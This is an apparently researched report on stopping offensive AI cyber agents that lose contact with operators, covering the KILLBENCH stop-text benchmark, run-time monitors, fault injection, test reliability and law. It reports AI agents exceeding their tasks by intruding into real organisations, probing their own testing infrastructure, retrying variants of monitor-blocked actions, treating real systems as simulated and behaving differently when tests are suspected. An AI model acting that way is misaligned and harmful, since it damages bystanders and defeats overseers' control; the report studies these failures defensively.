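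Dubber and Lazar concede that a large model split between distant machines would run slowly and might lose contact with parts of itself. In 2025 they thought such a system was a few years away. Until then, a capable agent probably needs powerful hardware in a few places, which outsiders can look for.

### Text that tells an agent to stop

The owner of an affected website controls at least the text that the agent reads there. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) presents KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether such text can make an agent abandon a harmful task.

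The agents browse copies of websites and carry out tasks such as harvesting personal data or scanning a site for weaknesses. The 550 harmful requests cover eight kinds of harm, and each is disguised by one of ten known tricks for getting past a model's refusals. The stop text always appears on the second page the agent opens. The researchers tested four models (Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6) in three set-ups: a standard agent, one that also sees images, and one instructed to ignore any stop text. They separately tested a fifth model, a version of Qwen with its safety training removed.

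The main measure, the halt rate, leaves out agents that refused before they saw the text. If 30% of agents refuse at once and another 35% halt as soon as they read the text, the halt rate is 35/70, or 50%. Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on 250 harmless tasks on pages containing the same texts.

| Text on the page | Average halt rate on harmful tasks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
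| None | Not applicable | 79% |
| A direct command to stop | 46% | 1% |
| A legal warning citing computer-crime laws | 23% | 2% |
| Text meant to convince the agent that its task is illegitimate | 47% | 22% |
| A string of characters optimised by computer | 4% | 48% |

Results varied widely by model and text. The text about illegitimacy halted the image-reading version of Grok-4.3 in 98% of cases, while the average for Gemma4 across all texts was only 9%. The legal warning almost never halted the Qwen model without safety training, but the direct command still halted it in 36% of runs, so removing a model's safety training evidently doesn't stop it from obeying instructions on a page.

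The agents told to ignore stop text are the closest match to an offensive system. Its builders would surely include such an instruction, because otherwise any target could steer the agent. The most effective stop text halted these agents only 16% of the time. At that rate, about 585 of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face intrusion would have carried on even if all of them had read the text.

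The text would probably work less well in practice, because an agent may never open the page that contains it. KILLBENCH also ran each combination only once, covered only web browsing, and did not check whether the agents that carried on did harm. Its harmless tasks show that a site displaying the text on every page would turn away its customers' agents too. Lee and colleagues suggest putting it only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. A company under attack, though, might be willing to block every agent for a few hours.

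### Disrupting an agent that nobody can cut off

Other proposals target the outside services a rogue agent needs. Cloud companies could check who is renting their computers; they now mostly confirm that the customer can pay. If they suspect an agent, they could slow its processors or suspend its credentials. With strong evidence of major danger, they could cut the power by hand, since a capable agent might sabotage a software switch. Banks could refuse large payments from unregistered agents.

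Internet providers could discard traffic between an agent and its copies. This works poorly if the traffic passes through Tor, because a provider can see that a machine is using Tor but not what it is contacting. The most drastic idea is to disconnect large parts of the internet temporarily, which would require many companies and governments to act together and could easily do more damage than the agent.

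Dubber and Lazar want research into attacking the agent itself. Defenders might feed it corrupted data to make it behave erratically, or lure its copies into decoy networks to study and dismantle them. But the most reliable ways of confusing a model require its weights, and other methods often take hundreds or thousands of attempts with feedback. A defender who meets an unknown agent for a few minutes has neither the weights nor the chance to make that many attempts. Defenders have better prospects if the agent uses a model that anyone can download, because they can practise on their own copy.

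Nobody has shown that these measures would stop a capable agent that has escaped its operator, and even their supporters describe many of them as theoretical or untested. Dubber and Lazar therefore also recommend preparing for the measures to fail by separating critical networks from each other and keeping manual controls for water and power.

### Could enemies use the same stop?

A stop that outsiders can use is also open to the operator's enemies. Aimé and Meslay, who took over the PlugX malware's address for Sekoia, warned in *Unplugging PlugX* (2024) that anyone who owned the address or could intercept its traffic could send the infected machines any command they liked. Sekoia bought the address for $7, and a criminal could have done the same.

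How much this matters depends on what the channel can do. PlugX would accept any order, but WannaCry's address could only be used to make the worm quit. An enemy who finds a stop-only channel can end the operation, but the target's defenders are already trying to do that by blocking the agent's connections. If an enemy does use the channel, the operator bears the loss, whereas strangers bear the losses when there is no such channel. The exception, which also applies to the operator's own stop, is when the agent is partway through a change that is dangerous to leave unfinished.

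The stop should also not depend on outsiders keeping something running. WannaCry spread whenever it got no reply from a particular web address, so vandals flooded that address with traffic to try to revive the worm. A foothold on a lease instead disables itself when renewals stop arriving. If Coreflood had worked that way, seizing its five servers would have been enough to stop it, and nobody would have needed to send commands to strangers' computers.

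Digital signatures can limit who can send a stop order. The system carries a public key, which can check a signature but not create one, and the matching private key stays elsewhere. An enemy who captures a copy of the system and takes it apart still cannot forge the order. But requiring a signature also shuts out helpful strangers such as Hutchins, and a victim may not know whose key to ask for. Hugging Face did not know for most of a week which operator's agents had attacked it.

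An operator could deal with this by giving a second key to an organisation that victims already contact, such as a national computer emergency team. A thief who stole that key could halt the operation but not redirect it.

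## How can anyone show that a safe state will work?

A lease, a gateway or a spare stop key can fail when it is needed, so an operator should have evidence beforehand that it works. Engineers get such evidence by proving from the design that a part must behave correctly, or by testing it so often that a fault would very probably have shown up, but neither method works well for an AI model.

### Why nobody can verify the whole model

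Checking a model exhaustively would mean trying every text it might receive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts that are 100 fragments long, and an agent on a long job works with many thousands of fragments at a time. A model's output is also usually partly random, so trying each text once would not show every way the model might respond.

Engineers can sometimes prove a property of a program without running it on every input, but they first need an exact definition of the property. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) regard full verification of general-purpose models as technically remote and note that many open-ended tasks are hard even to specify. "Do not harm bystanders" is clear enough to a person, but nobody has turned it into a formula that a computer could check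 a model against.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys ways to verify agents and finds a weakness in each method. Methods that explore every possible sequence of actions fail on realistic tasks because there are far too many sequences. Using another language model as the checker scales easily but proves nothing. Monitors that check actions as they happen have worked best in practice, but their guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead.

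### A small limiter around an untrusted agent

In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this episode to introduce run-time assurance, in which a simple mechanism overrides a controller, human or AI, that nobody can fully verify.

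The best-known version, the Simplex architecture, has three parts: an untrusted controller, a simple monitor and a trusted fallback. In an offensive system that works through a gateway, it could operate like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as connecting to a new address.
2. The monitor, which runs in the gateway, checks the action against fixed rules. The address must be on the list, the lease must be current, and no cap may have run out.
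3. If the action passes, the gateway carries it out unchanged.
4. If the action breaks a rule, the gateway blocks it, and the agent may propose something else.
5. If the grounds for letting the agent act at all have gone, for instance because the lease has expired or the log has failed, the monitor hands control to the fallback. The fallback finishes or reverses any change under way by a tested procedure, then blocks the agent's traffic and cancels its credentials.
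6. The fallback stays in control until a person authorises a restart.

The fallback can be crude. Engineers can verify the F-16's system because it performs only one manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues add that the proof does not become harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the controller changes. An operator could therefore replace the AI model every few months and keep the same proof.

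The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. *Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes the safe region, which contains every state within the system's limits, from a smaller recovery region, where the fallback can always keep the system safe. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. Likewise, an agent halfway through rewriting an industrial controller may have done no damage so far. If the fallback can neither finish nor reverse the change, the system has already left the recovery region, and the monitor should have blocked the first step.

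*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex guarantees safety only if the monitor and fallback run correctly in every cycle, because the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. An agent that takes over the gateway therefore removes the guarantee.

### What a proof covers

*Tether* (2026) shows what verifying the limiter can involve. It describes a monitor that enforces a written policy on an agent, for example that secret data must never enter the agent's working text. The policy in its experiments has seven such safety properties, and a machine-checked proof shows that they hold after any finite sequence of permitted actions. A language model helps write the proofs, but the proof checker Lean has to accept them, so nobody needs to trust the model.

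The proof shows that the policy has those properties, but not that it is the right policy. *Tether* acknowledges that writing a realistic policy is tedious and error-prone. If an operator puts the wrong company on the list of destinations, the agent can attack that company without violating the policy, and the proof still holds. Similarly, *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) says that certified limits depend on fixed tests of what counts as a forbidden action, or on stated assumptions about probabilities, and do not amount to safety in every sense.

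*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies an agent's plan before the agent starts. When it blocks an unsafe action, it uses the plan to guide the agent. On several benchmarks of everyday tool use, agents using *Soteria* succeeded on average 1.7 times as often as with the best alternatives, and none broke the policy. An intruding agent's plan would be harder to verify because the agent has to revise it whenever it learns something about the network, and each revision would need a new proof.

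Blocking individual steps is also not enough, because a series of permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that when a monitor blocks the direct unsafe route, agents look for other unsafe routes. Anthropic saw the same behavior when it replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a monitor from its coding product. The monitor would have denied 66% of the model's actions, and the model often responded to a denial by trying a slightly different version of the blocked action. Rules about totals, such as a cap on the total number of new addresses, are harder to evade this way than rules about individual actions.

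### What is lost on a foreign network

The F-16's system has the aircraft's instruments and a stored map of the terrain, but a gateway has only the destination address, the amount of data and any commands that pass through it. The gateway has no record of which server runs a hospital's appointments or what an administrator changed an hour ago.

Zheng and colleagues explain that a monitor can detect a failed safety condition only if the system exposes the relevant facts to it. No monitor can directly check conditions that depend on hidden states or the future. Hobbs and colleagues add that a proof's guarantee is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model used in the proof. On someone else's network, the operator's model is mostly guesswork, and the defenders may be falsifying the evidence.

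An operator can still prove claims only about its own side of the gateway. With a sound design, it can show that no traffic passes after the lease expires, or that the agent never contacts more than 50 addresses. It can't show that those addresses all belong to the target, that reversing a change will restore a service, or that a foothold on someone else's machine has closed. The recovery region is also unknown, because nobody can calculate which changes are still reversible on machines they have never inspected.

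The F-16's collision-avoidance system must not take over if a part it relies on has failed, because a faulty recovery could itself crash the aircraft and there is normally a pilot to fly it. An unsupervised agent needs the opposite rule because it has no human to take over. When its monitor loses the information it needs, the fallback should take control, unless halting would itself be dangerous.

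### Fault injection

Proofs cover only what the designers thought of, so the operator also has to cause faults on purpose and observe how the system responds, which engineers call fault injection. Four faults matter most here.

| Fault | What the tester does | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Blocks lease renewals, including halfway through a change | Traffic stops when the lease runs out, and nothing restarts when the link returns |
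| Expired credentials | Cancels the agent's access during a task | The gateway refuses any replacement the agent finds |
| False scope | Puts a stand-in for a stranger's machine on the list | A separate check of ownership stops the agent before it changes anything |
| Impossible task | Switches off the target | The agent can end the run, and a cap ends it if the agent doesn't |

Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's tests had never included a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution in scope. Anthropic has since added such tasks. The exit failed in the January incident, which is a reason to test whether the exit works as well as whether the agent is willing to use it.

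AISI once carried out the fourth test by accident, when a faulty set-up made a hacking task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but the case shows that fault injection can provoke the behaviour it is meant to detect. Testers should check that the cyber range is sealed before they make the task impossible.

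A well-behaved agent is a poor test of an enforced stop because it may halt on its own before the stop takes effect. Each test therefore needs a second run with something that won't stop voluntarily. A short script that keeps sending traffic is enough for simple cases. For harder ones, Anthropic has already built a suitable model, a version of Opus 4.8 trained to be more willing to cheat for rewards. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version attacked in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary models Anthropic tested attacked in any run.

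### Stop drills and continuous probing

A stop drill also tests the staff. Someone raises a realistic alarm without warning, and an observer records when staff notice it, when they decide to stop the system, and when the last connection closes. A drill that starts with the order to stop would miss any delay before that order. That delay was the problem at OpenAI on 20 September, when staff acknowledged an alert quickly but took hours to end the run.

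Drills should also include false alarms. During development of the F-16's collision-avoidance system, one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers accordingly ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third.

Test results go out of date as the system changes. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a security gap, even if each looks harmless. It is therefore developing tools that regularly use its own models to attack its research environment, and automated probes that check whether its controls still work. In the meantime, existing security teams are doing the first assessments.

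This is a sensible plan, since agents found the flaws in OpenAI's package server that its staff had missed. However, a probing agent is itself an offensive agent inside the boundary, so it needs its own scope, lease and stop. It may also overlook the same flaws as other models with similar training. In an offensive operation, the operator could probe its own gateway every hour, but not a stranger's network.

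### A pass-or-fail audit

Kang and colleagues propose a way to reach a verdict from all this evidence. Their audit matrix for defensive agents, part of the SecODD framework, has a row for each incident and four criteria for judging it. The last column shows their result for the hypothetical agent that mistook a planned migration for ransomware and isolated a server.

| Check | Condition for a pass | Result |
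|---|---|---|
| Envelope | The action was permitted in those circumstances | Fail |
| Evidence | At least 95% of the required records are available | Pass |
| Human control | 95% of overrides arrive within the time limit, and records show two approvals for the most serious actions | Pass |
| Recovery | Staff have rehearsed a rollback or a limited fallback | Pass |

In the second hypothetical case, where an agent locked out a whole organisation, both the envelope and human control fail, because the matter reached a person only after the agent had acted. Because of such failures, the company in the first case can no longer claim to have taken due care with that response, and the agent in the second can no longer take serious actions alone.

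These results are illustrative and based on invented facts, and operators may adjust the thresholds. The defaults are lenient for an offensive system. One override in 20 can arrive too late without failing the check, and 5% of the records can be missing, which could include the one that explains the accident. The recovery check requires staff to have rehearsed a fallback, which is easier than showing that the fallback worked. The envelope check would be the hardest to apply honestly, because the auditor would need to know what was happening on somebody else's network at the time.

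### How many clean runs are enough?

If a system fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A hundred clean runs show only that the rate is below 3%. For functions that act only occasionally, the highest integrity level in IEC 61508 requires a rate below 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 clean runs to show. If one run fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

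GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, 30,000 runs would take 53 years of running time and cost about $5 million. A large laboratory could do this by running many at once, but it would have to start again after any significant change to the model or harness. Aviation's standard for the worst failures is about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody establishes this by testing alone, because it would take three billion hours without such a failure.

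Testing the limiter takes far less time. If cutting the link and checking the gateway takes a minute, 30,000 tests take three weeks. But the tests have to differ, because a gateway that passes one test will probably pass 30,000 identical ones, and the repeats add almost no evidence. Testers should vary the load, the timing and the part that fails. Even then, the figure applies only to conditions like those they tried, and an opponent will look for others.

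Small tests can also miss a real decline. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training in accepting failure and respecting boundaries, and one without. The version without the extra training scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and staff found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the extra training a mistake.

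### Two counts that do not compare

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic first reported intrusions in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. For several reasons, the roughly 1,900-fold difference between these rates does not measure the relative danger of the two sets of runs.

The totals cover different sets of runs and use different definitions. AISI's runs all came from a single evaluation that deliberately gave models internet access. Anthropic's total covers every evaluation run in which it thought a model could have got online, and many of those models probably had no reason to try. AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, so the malicious code that a maintainer refused would probably not have qualified. The search behind Anthropic's figure also missed some transcripts,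 and a later search raised the count to seven.

The runs were also not independent. Some of AISI's agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left, and four of Anthropic's six runs came from one exercise with the same misleading company name. The overall rate also depends on the mix of models. Nine of AISI's ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none in 44 runs, but even if those runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

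### When the model suspects a test

AISI reported in December 2026 that models increasingly identify their situation as a possible test, so good behaviour in a test has become weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make the results look worse. In Anthropic's simulated version of the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in about three quarters of the runs where it did severe harm. In the rest, it accepted the infrastructure as real but took the people for bots or actors. Because the model was right that nothing in the test was real, Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world, where the same model was wrong about this and attacked anyway.

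A gateway works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, which is another reason to rely on it more than on the agent. But a test may understate how hard the agent would try to defeat the gateway in real use, because a model may try less hard when it detects signs of a test. The uncooperative stand-ins help with this problem because their makers can ensure that they try to defeat the gateway during tests.

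### Safeguards that fail together

Operators often hope to reach a very low failure rate by combining two ordinary safeguards, such as a gateway that blocks traffic and a separate control that cuts off computing power. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, such as a login service that both need. That cause disables both 0.1% of the time. The remaining failures, at 0.9% for each safeguard, coincide by chance another 0.008% of the time. Both safeguards now fail at once about 0.11% of the time, roughly 11 times as often as in the simple calculation.

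Adding a third safeguard that depends on the same login service barely helps, because the shared cause still defeats all three 0.1% of the time. Reducing the proportion of failures due to that shared cause from a tenth to a hundredth helps much more. Two safeguards would then both fail only 0.02% of the time.

Testing each safeguard separately won't show whether they fail together, since each still fails 1% of the time either way. Testers have to list what the safeguards share, such as power, clocks, cables and login services, then switch off each shared part and check both safeguards at once. OpenAI's secrets store was one such shared part, because it held the credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

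A mistaken belief can also be a shared cause of failure. Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated misled both the model and one of Anthropic's monitors, so a single error disabled the model's caution and the check on it. A person can be a shared cause too, because if two otherwise independent alarms page the same engineer, one wrong judgement, like the one at OpenAI on 27 June, defeats both.

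## What do law and military policy require when control is lost?

No treaty requires an autonomous cyber system to have a safe state. Several rules imply that it needs one, because a government can be sure of obeying them only if its system stops when contact fails. The clearest written requirement is in a US military directive, but that directive exempts cyber systems. Which rules apply depends mainly on whether there is an armed conflict and whether a government or a company operates the system.

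### Attacks in armed conflict

International humanitarian law, the law of war, applies only during an armed conflict. Many of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but many of the protocol's rules bind every state as customary law. Article 57 covers precautions, including the duties to take constant care and to cancel an attack that has gone wrong.

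| Duty | What it requires | What it implies if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only military targets, and in case of doubt presume that a target is civilian | The system halts when it meets a machine it cannot identify |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | Approval lapses once the facts behind it may have changed |
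| Constant care | Take care to spare civilians throughout the operation | The operation ends if nobody can follow it |
| Cancel or suspend | Call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive | The system has a stop that needs no order |

The last column is inference, since the treaty does not mention lost links. The treaty defines an attack as an act of violence against the enemy, so an agent that only spies is probably not attacking. The duty of constant care covers military operations in general, not only attacks.

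The duty to cancel is hard to apply when control is lost, because it depends on what "becomes apparent" and the operator can no longer see what the agent is doing. Suppose a commander approves an attack at 8.00 on a server that handles only air-defence data. The link to the agent fails at 8.30, a hospital starts using the server at 9.00, and the attack takes effect at 10.00. On a literal reading, the commander never had to cancel, because nobody on the attacking side knew about the hospital.

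Article 57 is better applied to what the commander did at 8.00. It also requires all feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack, and a commander who knows that links fail has arguably breached that duty by choosing an agent that will continue the attack without one. A one-hour lease would have stopped this attack by 9.30 at the latest.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander attacking an isolated network could fairly argue that a live link was not feasible. The commander would have a harder time arguing that an expiry date was not feasible, since even Stuxnet had one.

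### Can an attack without live control be lawful?

Lawyers worry that autonomous cyber systems will break these rules without anyone intending it. Several of them require a reasonable commander's judgement, for instance on how much civilian harm is excessive, and software cannot yet make that judgement. One answer is for the commander to make it beforehand and build the result into the system.

This works for a narrow class of attacks. The commander must have confirmed a military target that the software can recognise from technical data. The target must have no connection to civilian systems, and its surroundings must not change. The software must be predictable and abort when in doubt. Some scholars think Stuxnet would have qualified if its makers had used it in a war, but they give a lot of weight to where the physical damage occurred and little to the infected machines outside Iran. Even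 if they are right, it would be hard to make an agent built on an AI model predictable enough.

Legal proposals for AI agents usually have a person supervise the attack, with the ability to call it off. Some of the legal literature calls this person a "fail-safe mechanism", but the arrangement is not fail-safe in the engineering sense, because the supervisor cannot stop the attack if the communication link fails.

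Another approach is due diligence, which requires a state to do what it reasonably can to prevent a violation. Failing to do so can itself be a breach. The law does not list the measures a state must take, and states have published almost nothing about their practice, so scholars have suggested some. Coco and Dias propose that AI-enabled systems should deactivate after a set time or when a critical safety feature degrades, act only above a minimum level of accuracy, and let a person override them.

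Of these, only deactivation deals directly with a lost link, and it is close to a lease. Training commanders, giving them technical advisers and mapping the civilian networks around a target make mistakes less likely, but they don't stop an agent that has already made one. Human control should count as diligence only if the person can intervene in time.

Article 58 also requires the defending side to protect its own civilians from attacks as far as feasible. In cyber operations, this includes separating military networks from civilian ones. The separation makes a stray agent less likely to escape the military network, but it can also prevent the attacker's stop order from reaching the agent.

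### Reviewing the weapon beforehand

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. They need to consider its normal and expected use, not every possible misuse. Losing the link to an offensive agent is an expected event, so a proper review has to cover what the agent does next. The legal scholar Lewis's 16-point checklist for AI weapons includes deactivation and critical safety features.

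A reviewer could hardly approve an agent under Article 36 if its makers could not say how it behaves without a link to its operators, although the article does not explicitly require a safe state. Keeping the review current is difficult because a modification that changes what a weapon does needs a new review, and an operator may replace an agent's model every few months. Few states have publicly reviewed any cyber capability, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty to review binds states outside the treaty. The duty also covers only weapons, so it excludes agents built for spying.

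### Peacetime rules between states

Most cyber operations take place outside armed conflict. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army's research centre, Haataja (2024) examines the rules that protect one state from another in these cases.

| Rule | What breaks it | Does an accident count? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the use of force | Effects comparable to those of conventional force, such as physical destruction or injury | Yes |
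| Sovereignty | Disputed: France and Iran suggest any unauthorised entry, while New Zealand requires more | Yes, if the effects are serious enough |
| Non-intervention | Coercing a state over matters it may decide freely, such as its political system | No, because coercion requires intent |

Britain does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. AISI is part of the UK government, so its agents' actions are probably attributable to the British state. If the malicious code that one agent submitted had run on a French government server, France could have called it a breach of sovereignty, and Britain could have replied that no such rule exists.

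A state cannot escape responsibility by showing that its agent acted unexpectedly. Haataja treats autonomous software as a tool and gives Stuxnet as an example. If it had wrecked equipment in a country its makers never meant to attack, they would have unlawfully used force against that country, even though they did so by accident.

The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, says a state must end a continuing violation and make full reparation for the injury. A state that cannot stop its own system cannot end a violation that the system is causing, so the duty implies having a working way to stop it. The duty may also imply clean-up, because an account left open on a foreign server could prolong the violation after the agent has halted.

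### Planned operations and automatic hack-back

Haataja considers a planned attack easier to keep lawful than automatic hack-back, in which a defensive system strikes at the source of an intrusion. The planners of an attack usually build the tool for one target and know what effects to expect. A hack-back system must determine who is responsible, whether the intrusion is grave enough to justify force, whether milder measures would be enough, and how much force is proportionate.

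In Haataja's hypothetical, a system called Chaos defends state A and disrupts computers in state B. If Chaos misidentifies the country responsible or responds too forcefully, A may have broken the law, and the conflict could escalate faster than people can intervene. Better software would not entirely solve this problem, because whether an incident amounts to an armed attack is partly a political decision that programmers cannot write into the system beforehand.

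This contrast fits Stuxnet better than it fits current agents. Haataja accepts that AI makes the effects of a planned operation harder to predict, and the 2026 incidents suggest that they can be much harder to predict. OpenAI planned its hacking test and set the agents' tasks but did not foresee the attack on Hugging Face.

Hack-back does have one advantage, an obvious fallback. If Chaos loses contact with its operators, it can stop acting abroad and keep blocking hostile traffic on A's own networks. This fallback is lawful because it has no effects in another state. An agent inside a foreign network has no equivalent fallback.

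Haataja also recommends limiting how long the software runs and how far it spreads, for example by having it erase itself after a set period. Having it disable itself instead would be better, because this would preserve the evidence.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, comes closest to requiring a safe state. An autonomous weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intends. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. If the link is down, the weapon cannot obtain that input, so it must terminate the engagement.

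The directive counts degraded communications, jamming and enemy cyberattacks among the causes of failure. It requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels, and adds that this does not mean never engaging a target. This is close to the engineers' idea of tolerable risk. But ending a cyber system's engagement would not deal with the residual effects.

The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The 2012 version had a similar exclusion. Haataja cites Paul Scharre, who helped write that version, as saying it excluded cyber operations mainly because they would have made the policy more complicated to draft.

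Removing the exclusion might not subject every cyber agent to senior review. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment are exempt. An agent that disables servers could fit that description, though the duty to terminate or ask would still apply to it.

The 2023 text may no longer be in force. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was therefore due by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* noted that it was still pending in July.

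Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter a week after the order what would offset the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. The letter lists the requirement that weapons "allow for termination" among the existing safeguards, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

US targeting doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. A revision in April anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon says a human always remains involved in critical decisions. In such a system, however, if the link were lost, the action would continue with no one monitoring it.

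### The US cyber strategy and private hackers

The White House promised in *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (6 March 2026) to use the US government's full range of offensive and defensive cyber operations and to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks. The seven-page strategy sets out priorities rather than operating rules. It also favours faster adoption of AI for defending networks, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America* (2026).

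A presidential memorandum of 12 August, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), went further. It sets up a programme in which vetted private companies spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups for the government. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, describe its main guardrails:

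- A programme director must approve each operation in writing, and a federal agency must closely supervise it.
- The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force.
- If an operation exceeds its approved limits, for instance by targeting an American's computer by mistake, the company must cease, carry out "minimization procedures" and notify the programme immediately.
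- The government may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

The duty to cease explicitly requires the company to stop offensive cyber operations, but it only implies a safe state, because it doesn't specify what the software should do if the company cannot reach it. In US surveillance law, minimisation means limiting what the government keeps and shares about Americans, so the term may not cover removing footholds. The required notice goes to the government, and Cooper and Chertoff find it unclear what remedies an affected American would have.

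The ban on lethal operations also leaves a wide gap. Wiping a foreign company's customer database would not obviously breach it.

Liability rules may matter more than guardrails to operators of AI agents, because a company that loses control of its agent could lose its legal protection at the same time. The main US anti-hacking law exempts lawfully authorised activity by law enforcement agencies, but no court has decided whether the exemption covers their contractors. The Supreme Court has ruled that contractors cannot claim the government's immunity for conduct the government did not order or authorise. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that bypasses its limits is by definition acting outside government supervision.

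The US government could still be responsible under international law, which can treat a company's conduct as the state's own when the company acts under the state's direction. This is more likely to cause trouble because the memorandum presumes that a foreign group has no ties to a state unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. An approved operation against supposed criminals could therefore turn out to be an attack on another government's proxies.

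Critics object mainly to what the memorandum leaves out. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* says the memorandum lacks details that will "make or break the effort". Cooper and Chertoff point out that it does not address foreign hacking laws, third-party lawsuits or insurance. CyberScoop (2026) quotes an expert who called it a "pretty big shift", and mentions earlier reservations about private companies joining in cyber offence.

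The written approvals address the common fear that companies would strike back at intruders on their own authority. The law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* interprets the memorandum as avoiding that outcome. Officials had until 11 October to write the operating procedures, which could require leases or other enforced stops.

### The European Commission and the 2026 incidents

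Companies ran most of the tests that went wrong in 2026. The rules between states do not bind companies directly, but the European Union's AI Act does. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

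The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that this exemption leaves the Commission with no power over the companies' tests. The companies can say that they meant to run simulations and that the agents reached real systems by accident. The Commission can answer that the exemption is meant for work that stays in the laboratory, and that these agents reached systems outside it.

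The exemption best fits OpenAI's unreleased research model, which did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It would be much harder to apply to a model already on sale at the time of the test. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the Act is weakest for tests in which developers switch off safeguards to find out what a new model can do.

The EU AI Act implies that AI agents need a safe state, but it does not say what an agent should do when its operator loses contact. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists loss of control and offensive cyber capability among those risks, and a provider could hardly manage either without a way to stop its agents. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes,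 so it does not cover a government's own offensive agents.

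## Why would an attacker build in a safe state?

A safe state reduces the value of every mission to the operator, while most of the harm it prevents would fall on strangers. Suppose a mission is worth 100 to the operator, and a safe state lowers that by 10 because the system sometimes stops needlessly. Without a safe state, there is a 5% chance of losing control, which would cause losses of 60 for the operator and 400 for other people. The safe state spares the operator an expected loss of only 3 (5% of 60), which is less than 10, so a selfish operator leaves it out. When everyone's losses are counted, it prevents an expected loss of 23 (5% of 460), so it is well worth having.

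These figures are invented, but they show two ways to change the operator's decision. Better engineering could bring the cost of the safe state below 3. Or other governments could add a penalty of 140, which would raise the operator's own loss to 200 and make the two choices equal. If victims can trace only half of such accidents, the penalty has to be 280.

### Reasons to leave it out

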